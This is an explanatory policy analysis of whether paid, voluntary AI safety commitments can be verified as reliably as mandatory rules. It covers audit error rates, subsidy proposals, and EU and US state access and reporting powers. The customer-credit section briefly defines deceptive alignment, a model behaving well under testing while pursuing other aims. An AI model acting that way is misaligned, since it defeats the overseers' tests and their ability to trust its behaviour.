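# Can paid, voluntary AI safety commitments be verified as reliably as mandatory rules?

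## What is being compared, and what reliable verification means

Companies that build advanced AI systems make public promises about safety, such as testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, or setting aside part of their computing power for safety research. Governments care about these promises because the harms at issue, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, would fall largely on people outside the company. A government that wants more safety than companies offer on their own can make a measure compulsory or pay companies to commit to it. RAND, a US research institute, notes that competitive pressure and inconsistent practice cast doubt on self-regulation, while overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm US competitiveness. With either approach, somebody has to check whether the company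 did what it promised or was required to do. The question is whether they can check a paid promise as reliably as compliance with a law.

Most of the argument concerns *frontier developers*, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts their number at roughly five.

### Pledges, paid pledges and rules

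A *voluntary commitment* is a safety promise that a developer may decline to make and may later withdraw unless a contract prevents it. Examples include OpenAI's pledge to devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety and Google's 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, which Google dropped in 2025. Wildeford uses the Google case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* to show that companies can abandon such promises whenever they want, with few immediate consequences.

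A *subsidised commitment* is a voluntary commitment that a developer makes in return for public money or another public benefit. The clearest AI example, still only a proposal, is the 25% tax credit for security and safety research in *AI Security Tax Incentives* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group. The benefit can also be a non-monetary *in-kind subsidy*, such as protection from lawsuits or preference in government purchasing. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 offered some legal protection to developers whose models a private body had certified (successive drafts are in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). Courts hearing injury or property claims would have presumed that these developers took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise.

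A *mandatory rule* is a legal duty that binds every developer within its scope, with penalties for breach. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework.

Economists treat rules and subsidies as separate instruments. In the formal model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), one company provides a general-purpose model and other firms build products on it. A rule sets a minimum safety level. A subsidy, which the regulator has to fund, makes safety investment cheaper for the provider or the firms.

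Real arrangements do not always fit these definitions neatly. Applying for a grant is voluntary, but the contract binds whoever signs it. Shanghai's subsidies for computing, model use and training data, set out in the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Notice on Applications for the 2026 "Mosu Shencheng" Subsidies* (2026), are an example, though not one about safety. On the application form, a company seeking help with data costs promises, under signature and seal, to keep using the data for its own models and to cooperate with later checks. Payers have two common ways to give recipients a financial reason to keep such promises. *Clawback* is the recovery of a payment from a recipient that turns out not to have met its conditions. A *milestone payment* is a sum fixed in advance that the payer releases only when the recipient has shown a specified result.

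Laws can require very little. The California act requires a company to have a framework and follow it, but leaves much of the content to the company, so in practice the law makes the company keep its own promises. Such bills usually seem to pass in this form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. South Korea's AI act is even weaker in places. As ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law* describes it, providers of high-impact systems should "endeavour" to obtain certification in advance and users "should prioritise" certified systems, but nobody has to use a certified system. Even a compulsory test can leave a developer free to proceed. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed US framework with a mandatory evaluation before release by the Center for AI Standards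 and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the system anyway.

Voluntary measures can acquire legal force. Courts that judge negligence often look at what comparable companies do, so, as Wildeford points out, a safety practice that spreads by choice may become the legal standard for everyone. Senate Bill 813, which became law in September 2026, works similarly. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire an auditor, but an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Governments can also pressure companies without a statute. When ARI presented *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), its blueprint for binding federal rules, it complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing model releases on unspecified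 criteria. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the US government forced Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company that signs a "voluntary" testing agreement with such a government may feel it has little choice.

The label "voluntary" or "mandatory" is therefore a poor guide to how well anyone can check a scheme. Better guides are who has to take part, whether participants can leave, what the checker may see, and the consequences of a breach.

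### One promise, three questions

OpenAI's 20% pledge also serves to separate three questions that debates about AI commitments often merge.

*Verification* is checking by someone other than the developer whether a claim about safety is true. For example, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing to safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, claimed it had not kept the commitment, and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, later reaffirmed the pledge. An outsider would need access to the company's computing records to determine whether it kept the commitment.

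That sort of check is feasible, at least in part. Applicants for Shanghai's computing subsidies must list every job they ran, with start and end times to the second, and bring the log files to the review for spot checks. In the application form's sample entry, the applicant rented 128 chips for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and used 10,190 of them, about 88%. But an auditor cannot tell from the logs what a job was for. An auditor of the OpenAI pledge would see that a training run took place and would then have to judge whether it counted as safety work, and much AI research makes a model both safer and easier to sell. This leaves room for *relabelling*, which means reporting other spending as safety spending to qualify for a payment.

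*Measurability* concerns whether the promised act made systems safer. *Input measures* record the resources a developer used, *process measures* record the steps it took, and *outcome measures* record how safe the result is. The 20% pledge is an input measure, a promise to test for dangerous capabilities before release is a process measure, and the rate at which a finished model helps with dangerous requests is an outcome measure. An auditor could account for every chip-hour in the 20% pledge and still not know whether the pledge made the models safer.

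*Additionality* is the part of a paid-for action that would not have happened without the payment. If a government had paid OpenAI to spend the 20% and the company had already planned to do so, its claim to have spent it would be true and the research might even be excellent, but the public would have gained nothing from the payment. To guard against this, ARI's proposal would give the credit only for spending above the previous year's level. This is a rough filter, because a company whose whole research budget is growing fast would qualify without changing its plans.

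Additionality matters for rules too, though people raise it less often. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a rule that requires no more safety than firms already choose does not change their investment. A redundant rule still costs money to administer, but a redundant subsidy also costs the full payment.

### How good is a check?

Three quantities determine how reliable a check is: the share of false claims it detects, the share of true claims it wrongly rejects, and the scheme's *coverage*, which is the share of relevant developers and activities it checks. A *false clearance* is a verifier's finding that a developer complied when it did not.

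In an invented example, developers in a scheme make 100 safety claims, of which 20 are false. The auditors catch 70% of the false claims and wrongly reject 5% of the true ones.

| | Claims made | Cleared | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| False | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 82 | 18 |

The auditors clear 82 claims, and 6 of those, about 7%, are false. A cleared claim is therefore much safer to trust than a random one, which has a 20% chance of being false. The rejections are less trustworthy than they look, because 4 of the 18, or 22%, fall on a developer that told the truth. These mistakes matter a good deal if a rejection leads to a fine or a clawback.

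The 7% does not depend on the auditors alone. Write *f* for the share of claims that are false, *d* for the share of false claims detected and *r* for the share of true claims wrongly rejected. The share of cleared claims that are false is then

*f*(1 − *d*) / [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)].

With the same auditors, fewer than 2% of cleared claims are false when *f* is 5%, but 24% are false when *f* is 50%. So a certificate becomes less reliable if payments attract developers with weak claims, or if fear of penalties leads developers to hide failures, even when the auditors work exactly as before. Payments and penalties both give companies some reason to lie, and it is hard to say in advance which gives more.

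Now suppose that those 100 claims come from only half of the industry. The other half stays out of the scheme and makes another 100 claims, which nobody checks. If 20 of these are also false, the auditors catch 14 of the industry's 40 false claims, and the share caught falls from 70% to 35%. The real share is probably lower, because a developer with something to hide has more reason to stay out. If 40 of the outsiders' claims are false, the auditors catch 14 out of 60, or 23%.

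Better auditing of the participants cannot make up for the half of the industry that stays out. If each half makes 20 false claims, a perfect audit of the participants would find only 20 of the 40, while a compulsory audit of everyone at the original 70% detection rate would find 28. But full coverage does not guarantee that more false claims are found. If the compulsory scheme's inspectors were so short of staff or access that they caught only 30%, they would find 12, fewer than the 14 the voluntary scheme would find at 70%.

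"As reliably" can thus mean two things. A customer choosing a model from a participating developer cares about the 7%, while a government worried about a catastrophe from any developer cares about the whole industry. For the government, coverage matters as much as the quality of the audit. With about five frontier developers, one refusal removes about a fifth of the coverage.

### What governments pay for now

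A short search of programmes in the United States, China and South Korea found no government that pays frontier developers for verified safety commitments. Such a programme may still exist, since the search did not cover Britain, the European Union, Japan or Canada. Several existing arrangements have some of its features.

In the United States, AI developers let the government test their models voluntarily and without visible payment. Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the two companies agreed to testing in August 2024, under memoranda of understanding that were not legally binding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. By then CAISI,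 which is part of the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which is considerable access for a voluntary arrangement. NIST mentions no payment to the companies.

China offers payments tied to some regulatory checks, but their purpose is industrial growth. The closest example to a paid safety commitment is in the Chongqing Commission of Economy and Information Technology's *Policies to Further Advance the "Starry Sky" Action Plan for Software and Information Services* (2025), which offers a company 500,000 yuan when one of its generative models first completes its filing with the national internet regulator. The payment rewards a single regulatory step, requires no further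 safety promise, and is listed among measures to promote the city's software industry. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area's *Guide to AI "Model Vouchers" for the First Half of 2026* (2026) rewards filing indirectly, by letting users recover up to half of what they spend on AI models, but only on models that have completed the national filing.

South Korea has a legal basis for something closer to a paid, voluntary scheme. Article 30 of its AI act covers "verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", in the wording of the KLRI contents list. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains that the science minister may support organisations that seek certification voluntarily. The amount of money and what a developer would have to show for it are not yet specified. California's Senate Bill 813, as enacted, keeps only a slight in-kind benefit, the use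 of an audit as evidence in court. It also settles a design question that any paid scheme would face, by allowing a state-designated auditor to take fees from the company it audits only if the fees do not depend on the result.

Grants to outside researchers are a separate matter. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, worth over $10 million, funds independent research with money from AI companies and philanthropists. A government could run a similar fund, but it would be buying research from people who do not build frontier models, so there would be no developer commitment to verify.

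Binding rules are only slightly further along. ARI counts three US states with frontier safety framework laws. Federal policy has relied mainly on executive orders and industry pledges. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the latest pledge, the White House accord of September 2026. In November 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* still listed mandatory frameworks for frontier developers among the bills awaiting Congress. Most evidence on how AI commitments fare therefore concerns unpaid ones, and evidence on payment has to come from proposals, formal models and programmes outside AI.

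### Three positions

Supporters of paid commitments argue that a developer who wants the money will agree to open its records, so an auditor can check compliance with a well-written contract at least as reliably as compliance with a law.

Supporters of binding rules answer that verification is reliable only where every developer has to submit to it and none can leave. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing and independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). ARI has moved from its tax credit to a blueprint for federal law.

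Others think legal form matters less than what the verifier is allowed to see and how many competent people it employs. The Institute for Security and Technology's remark that a mandatory test "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity" supports this view.

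## The case for paying developers, and how the proposals would check them

Supporters of payment argue that the cost of an AI accident falls mostly on people other than the developer. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the loss, while the developer keeps whatever it earned by releasing the model early. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative *externality*. *Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2024), a brief from the German economic research institute ZEW, calls this a market failure, because developers who bear only a fraction of the cost of safety failures invest too little in preventing them. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the US law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on making systems powerful as on making them safe.

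Safety research also helps competitors, who can use a technique that another lab publishes without sharing its cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers, together with high upfront costs, probably leave exploratory research most neglected. This is research into different ways of building AI, rather than refinements of the current approach.

Only the copying problem clearly calls for a subsidy, because a fine for accidents does not repay a lab whose rivals use its research for free. Fines or liability can make a developer take harm to outsiders into account, and Rehse and colleagues accept that bans, taxes and rewards could each in principle bring about the breakthroughs they want.

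The externality may also be a smaller part of the problem than its prominence suggests. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing towards very advanced AI and calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard before a lab accepts it. Labs deciding jointly would accept a reduction of 0.25 points on Gan's scale of accumulated hazard, while a lab deciding alone would require 8.3 points. Each lab's counting only its own share of the danger accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, and competition for commercial leadership accounts for 7.5. Gan set the strength of that competition to reproduce an assumed racing speed, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and do not measure it. Still, a payment that exactly corrected the externality could leave most of the pressure to hurry in place.

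### Why supporters expect payment to work

The political argument is that tax credits would meet less opposition than mandatory rules. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, cites the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for curbs on state regulation, and organised industry resistance to even light rules. Axios reported in March 2025 that Republicans had virtually no appetite for new AI regulation. A tax credit costs nothing to a company that ignores it, and senators who support one don't have to defend restricting American firms. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel add that tax incentives "can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable", which matters to a government that sees itself in a race with China.

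Payment also changes who has to produce the evidence. An inspector who enforces a rule usually has to show that a company broke it, whereas a company that claims a tax credit has to show that it qualifies. If the company withholds its records, it doesn't get paid. This is probably the best argument that outsiders can verify paid commitments well, because the company knows where the evidence is and now has a reason to share it.

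A company in a payment programme wants to show only the records that bear on its payment. A credit for research spending gives it a reason to show its payroll records and computing bills, but not to disclose worrying test results from a model that is about to go on sale. To get those results, a programme has to make payment depend on their disclosure.

Arbel also argues that governments do not yet know what to require. Studies have found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. Subsidised research could produce better tests and train people to run them, and a later law could use both.

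Arbel cites two precedents. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars, and the nuclear industry set up a body to regulate itself after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. These cases show that good practice can come before law. But Arbel does not suggest that a government paid for either, so they are weak evidence that payment would bring good practice sooner.

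### Four proposals

The proposals come from ARI (2025), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026), Arbel alone (April 2026) and ZEW (December 2024). The table lists the main payments they propose, in that order. The IRS is the US tax agency.

| Payment or benefit | Trigger | Who checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% tax credit | Safety and security research spending above the previous year's | Treasury and IRS, with advice from NIST and others | Spending, published findings, a public safety policy |
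| Research credit | Spending on safety research | IRS | Detailed records of the work, compared with industry benchmarks |
| Customer credit | Purchase of a certified AI product | A certifier | Compliance with published safety standards |
| Procurement charter | "Demonstrating safety leadership" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Medal and leaderboard | Breakthrough research, or solving a recognised safety problem first | An attestation body, for the leaderboard | Solved problems; medallists also publish some practices or tools |
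| Milestone payment | Being first to reach a set level of safety | Independent testers and judges, in a programme run by the EU | Results of attacks on the model, plus tests of its usefulness |

Protection from lawsuits is another possible benefit, but none of the four relies on it.

### Credits for research spending

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, the memo behind the 25% credit, lists eight kinds of qualifying research. They include defences against attack and work on *alignment* (getting AI systems to act in line with human values), but also data privacy and "human-AI collaboration". The last category could cover much ordinary product design, so a tax inspector would have to decide whether a study of how office workers use an AI assistant counted as safety research or was just market research.

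The publication condition would help with that, because outside researchers could read the findings and judge whether the money had bought safety work. An inspector couldn't judge that from a payroll. But the memo allows companies to redact sensitive results, and some of the most important safety work is sensitive. Publication also gives the results to competitors, so the credit has to compensate the company for the advantage it loses. Arbel would instead address copying through patents that owners must license to everyone at modest royalties.

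The safety-policy condition is weaker. A company has to maintain a public document that covers matters such as security, incident response and what it will do if a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. ARI does not make payment depend on whether the company follows it. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so this condition would add little for them.

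Even the size of the credit is uncertain. In ARI's worked example, a hypothetical company with $40 million of qualifying research receives 25% of the whole sum, or $10 million. The previous year's spending is therefore a threshold for qualifying and isn't subtracted from the total. ARI then treats the $10 million as income exempt from tax, which would save the company $2.1 million at the US corporate rate of 21%, or about 5% of its research spending. A true credit would save it the full $10 million. A loss-making developer would gain nothing immediately from either unless the government let it claim the credit in cash or sell it, and ARI mentions both options.

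Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's research credit relies on similar evidence. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), the first draft of their article, would have the IRS draw on its experience with ordinary research credits and require detailed safety documentation, according to an automatically generated summary on Arbel's website. The tax scholar Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel acknowledged that without accepted measures, officials would struggle to tell real safety work from a superficial effort, and that tax authorities may lack the expertise to do so. Arbel says the finished article includes attestation and audit mechanisms to address this.

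The proposal changed between draft and publication. According to its abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), the draft had four parts, one of which was a set of escalating tax penalties for non-compliance. The 2026 abstract has three, and replaces the penalties with recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. A penalty can exceed the benefits a company received, but recapture is limited to those benefits, which may be very little compared with the harm. Recapture also comes late. In the draft, a significant safety failure triggered it, so nobody would need to have found the problem beforehand.

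### The orphan drug precedent

Arbel's main model is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewards companies for developing treatments for rare diseases. Arbel argues that large drug companies could already afford this research but had better uses for the money, and that the Act's tax credit changed their spending at the margin. AI companies are also rich, and Arbel claims that OpenAI's safety team ended up with 1% to 2% of computing power after the company pledged 20%. With so little going to safety, even a small shift of resources toward it could matter.

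The drug credit, however, is much easier to check. As BioSpace's *IRA Leaves Orphan Drugs Stranded Even as Regulators Promise Progress* explains, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first designates a drug as a treatment for a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. The company can then claim 25% of its clinical testing costs, according to the accounting firm Withum. The tax agency therefore does not have to decide whether the medicine deserves support. Regulators can count patients, and the cost of a clinical trial is hard to confuse with other spending. None of the AI proposals includes a similar designation for safety research.

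The credit was also not the only incentive behind the more than 650 orphan drugs approved since 1983. The same law exempts companies from certain fees and gives them seven years without competition, but only after the FDA approves the drug. That exclusivity may be worth far more than the credit. The precedent therefore supports combining help with costs and a large reward for verified success, whereas a credit for spending provides only the help with costs.

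Eyal-Cohen and Arbel concede part of the contrast. According to Narotzki, they answer that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability research, so governments should begin with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine those categories later. That is a reasonable way to start a programme, but it means officials would be least able to detect relabelling in the early years.

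### Customers, contracts and medals

A tax credit for customers would require checking a developer's product rather than its spending. Arbel imagines a business choosing between two AI services, only one of which comes with a 10% tax credit. To qualify, a service would need certification for properties such as robustness against attack and resistance to *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well under testing while pursuing other aims. The credit would also influence foreign developers that want American customers, just as US incentives for energy-efficient appliances influenced manufacturers abroad. But the scheme would work only if the certification were reliable, and whether anyone can soundly test for deceptive alignment is a separate and harder question.

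Arbel's "AI Safety Charter" would give selected companies priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data. These benefits could be valuable to a developer that cares little about a tax credit. But the charter is still too vague to verify, because Arbel does not define safety leadership or say who would judge it. Simpler compliance is also a questionable reward if the government relies on the regulation being simplified to learn about safety problems.

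The prestige awards would cost less. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, modelled on the Baldrige Award for quality, which carries no cash prize. Arbel also proposes a public leaderboard of who solves recognised safety problems first, and argues that a lab cannot consistently fake the achievement needed to top it. But safety benchmarks often track general capability. If the leaderboard's problems did too, a lab could win without faking anything by building a stronger model and doing no safety work. And since there are only about five frontier developers, three medals a year would be scarce only if many other organisations competed for them.

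### Payment for results

Under ZEW's programme, the EU would set a series of safety milestones, such as a level of factual accuracy, and pay a fixed sum to the first developer whose model reached each one. Others could then compete for the next. Firms, universities and other institutions could enter, and a board of experts would advise on the milestones, measures and rewards. Developers would gain nothing by relabelling their work, because the reward wouldn't depend on how they described it or how much they had spent.

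The test would use *red teaming*, in which people or automated systems try to make a model misbehave. Challengers would attack the model, and validators would judge how far it had misbehaved. Rehse and colleagues expect the combined verdict of many testers with different methods to be hard to game. A fixed test would be easier to beat, for example by training a model to avoid a list of forbidden words while still giving the same dangerous help in different words. Entrants would also have to show that their models were useful, perhaps through blind comparisons by the public, because a model could otherwise pass the safety test by never answering.

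The example milestone rewards developers for reducing errors, which they already have commercial reasons to do because customers want accurate answers. The EU could therefore pay for progress that would have happened anyway. A milestone for refusing help with biological weapons would probably add more safety, because most of the people who benefit from those refusals are not customers.

The EU would also have to decide how much to pay. If it asked developers how much they needed, they would exaggerate. Rehse and colleagues therefore propose *choice-matching*. Developers register in advance, and the EU asks a random group of them for the smallest reward that would make them compete and the price they would pay for AI chips. Each is then offered chips at the price named by another developer that asked for a similar reward, and would ideally have to buy them.

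Suppose developer A needs a reward of €50 million and values a batch of chips at €20 million, while developer B needs €100 million and values the same batch at €30 million. If A pretends to need €100 million, the EU treats it like B, and A has to pay €30 million for chips worth €20 million to it, which discourages exaggeration. But B could claim to need only €50 million and get its chips for €10 million less than they are worth to it. The chip offer gives developers a reason to understate the reward they need, while the hope of a bigger reward gives them a reason to overstate it. Nothing in the brief guarantees that these incentives cancel out and lead developers to answer truthfully.

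Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might misunderstand the mechanism or collude. Having few participants would worsen both the collusion problem and the matching, and Rehse and colleagues say that Europe has very few serious contenders. As a fallback, they would accept rough estimates and set rewards on the high side when in doubt.

### Would a lab bother to cheat?

Arbel calls the difficulty of separating safety research from capability research the most serious objection to research subsidies. In addition to proposing audit mechanisms, Arbel argues that labs' incentives to invest in capabilities "are already saturated". Labs already have enough reason to build stronger models, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputation on an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy into capability work.

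This answers a worry about diversion but doesn't address relabelling, where a lab keeps its plans and changes only what it calls them. A lab that already plans a $100 million project on the border between safety and capability can call it safety research, claim a 25% credit, and pay $25 million less tax. Relabelling takes some paperwork and carries a risk of discovery, but a profit-seeking company has a reason to do it however well funded its capability research is. The risk to its reputation is also limited, because tax returns are confidential and the label may be arguable. ARI's publication condition would increase that risk.

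Suppose a lab can use $100 million of computing for a capability project that it values at $150 million or a safety project that it values at $110 million. A $25 million credit does not close the $40 million gap, so the lab chooses capability. It would switch only if the gap were smaller than $25 million. Relabelling other work as safety would earn the same credit without giving up the capability project. A subsidy small enough that labs would not cheat to get it will therefore often be too small to change what they do.

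Arbel could reply that the credit needs to change only a few close decisions, because so little safety work happens now. That is fair, and a 25% discount is large compared with a small safety budget. But none of the proposals offers evidence from AI companies on whether enough decisions are close.

A larger payment would change more decisions but also make cheating more profitable. For a developer with $10 billion in qualifying sales and $100 million in safety research spending, Arbel's 10% customer credit would be worth $1 billion a year to its buyers, 40 times the $25 million from a research credit. With that credit, a wrongly issued certificate would be very valuable, and the subsidy would no longer be "modest". Recapture alone would not deter relabelling either. If auditors caught 30% of false claims and only took back the money, a company could expect to keep 70% of what it falsely claimed.

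Even honest safety spending by developers may not raise total safety by the same amount. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a company that provides AI to business customers. The provider tends to invest too little in safety because it cannot charge customers for the full benefit, which is a reason to subsidise it. But the customers also make the AI safer for their own use. If they want 100 units of safety and the provider supplies 30, they add 70. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 50, they add only 50 and the total stays at 100. A small subsidy to the provider raises the total only where customers have stopped investing. The analysis covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophes, where customers would probably contribute less.

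Gan finds that in the catastrophic case, labs partly offset the benefit of more productive safety research by racing faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive in that model, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their old speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%, about three quarters of the potential gain. The starting figure of 75% is a scenario assumption, but the direction of the response matters for any payment that doesn't limit speed.

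Who receives the money also matters, at least if it ends up as general support. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and two co-authors, 2023) models subsidies for computing and finds that helping a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals often improves safety, while helping one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), more resources per firm always speed up the arrival of human-level AI, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms compete. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer, according to the summary by UChicago Harris (2026). A credit for relabelled work is effectively general support, so these results apply to it more directly than to a well-audited safety payment.

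### What became of the proposals

None of the four proposals seems to have become law or a working programme. ARI wanted its credit in the budget law that Congress was preparing in 2025. The enacted law appears to omit it, but restored the immediate deduction of research and development expenses (California Life Sciences, 2025). That deduction is not specific to safety, so it doesn't make safety research cheaper relative to capability research. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asked forecasters whether the United States or Britain would reward independent security audits of AI models with tax breaks before 2029. According to the question's background note, no such incentive had yet passed the proposal stage.

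ARI has since turned to binding federal rules. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan was published in a law review, and Arbel's charter and prizes and ZEW's milestones have apparently not been put into practice. By June 2026, Michel (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, was complaining in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that both parties now wanted new taxes in response to AI.

This record neither proves nor refutes the claim that payment is easier to enact than regulation. Strict AI rules have also failed in Congress, though the states have passed some rules. Meanwhile, companies have begun to promise audits without being paid. The White House accord of September 2026 commits six AI and chip companies to safety controls and audits, though Gan notes that it sets no penalties. To justify paying, a government would now have to get more than this promise, such as wider access for auditors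 or a contract the company could not leave.

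## The case that only binding rules can be verified reliably

Supporters of binding rules argue that a check is reliable only if the company cannot refuse it. The legislatures of California and New York took a similar view when they passed their laws on frontier developers, concluding that disclosure had to be mandatory and standardised. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the findings that open California's Senate Bill 53. In one of them, the legislature acknowledges that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but objects that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the point almost word for word.

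The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors and Anthropic among its supporters. OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing a year later. Companies that already test their models have a commercial reason to want testing to be mandatory, because it imposes the same cost on their rivals.

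The legislatures compared a law with unpaid promises, so their findings don't show that paid promises would fail in the same way. Anyone who thinks only binding rules can be verified reliably needs a longer argument with four premises: the state can compel a company to open its documents and models to inspection, lying to the state carries a penalty, the law covers every relevant developer, and no developer can leave when checking becomes inconvenient.

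### Compelling a company to open its records

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest powers of this kind, which belong to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The office can demand information in writing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as the foundation of enforcement, because the office cannot judge compliance without knowing what a model can do and how the company trained it. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can also evaluate a model itself if the written answers are insufficient, or to investigate a large-scale risk from one of the most capable models. *Article 92* has applied since 2 August 2026.

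Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) and the computers that host it when it evaluates the model. It may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. With access to the hosting computers, evaluators could confirm that they are testing the same model customers use. The Commission may also require the company to stop logging the evaluators' activity, so the company can't learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. Any outside experts work for the Commission, which must consider whether they had contracts with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

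Even so, the AI Office works mostly from documents that the company wrote, because the Act sets no schedule for evaluations and the office must decide to open each one. When it requests access, it must state the purpose, its reasons and a deadline, so it cannot carry out surprise inspections.

The American state laws give officials much less. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and, usually every three months, a summary of the company's own assessment of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The public gets the company's safety framework and a report on each new model, from which the company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The reporting sections of the act don't give any official the right to examine a model or the test results behind a summary. But the company must keep the unredacted text for five years,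 so a court could order the company to produce it in a later lawsuit.

New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on the same self-written frameworks and summaries. It adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can require further reporting by regulation, without a new law, but the act includes no audits or inspections.

Illinois went further in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's act as the third of its kind and the first to require an independent audit every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws that rely on developers' own reports. The audits begin in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. An auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including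 unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. The lead auditor must sign a report that covers the company's internal controls, any material breaches, the evidence reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The company still has a lot of control over this audit. It chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. It may require the auditor to read documents on company premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. It redacts the report before sending it to the state, so the attorney general, who would have to bring any case, sees less than the auditor did. The auditor mainly checks whether the company follows a framework that the company itself wrote, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

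One objection to the premise about compulsion is that a contract could provide for the same access. A government could copy the Commission's list (weights, code and employee-level access) into a funding agreement and pay only companies that sign it. Companies have already signed voluntary agreements under which CAISI, the US testing body, receives models with reduced safeguards. On paper, a well-written contract would reveal far more than California's law does.

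Supporters of binding rules can answer that legal compulsion matters most when a company refuses access. A company that refuses under a contract loses the payment and perhaps owes damages, while one that refuses the European Commission faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage. A funding agency could write a similar power into a contract, but only against companies that had signed. This argument works for the EU but not for California or New York, where officials have no comparable right of access.

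### Penalties for lying

Regulators rarely see everything, so they need companies to describe the rest truthfully. All three state laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. In the EU, a company that gives the AI Office misleading information risks a fine, and the Commission can reopen a closed case if it finds it relied on such information.

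Employees can expose lies that an inspector would miss. Illinois's act bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the authorities, and from using contracts to stop them reporting. California has similar protections, but amendments removed contractors from them before the bill passed. New York's amended act contains none, so employees there must rely on other laws.

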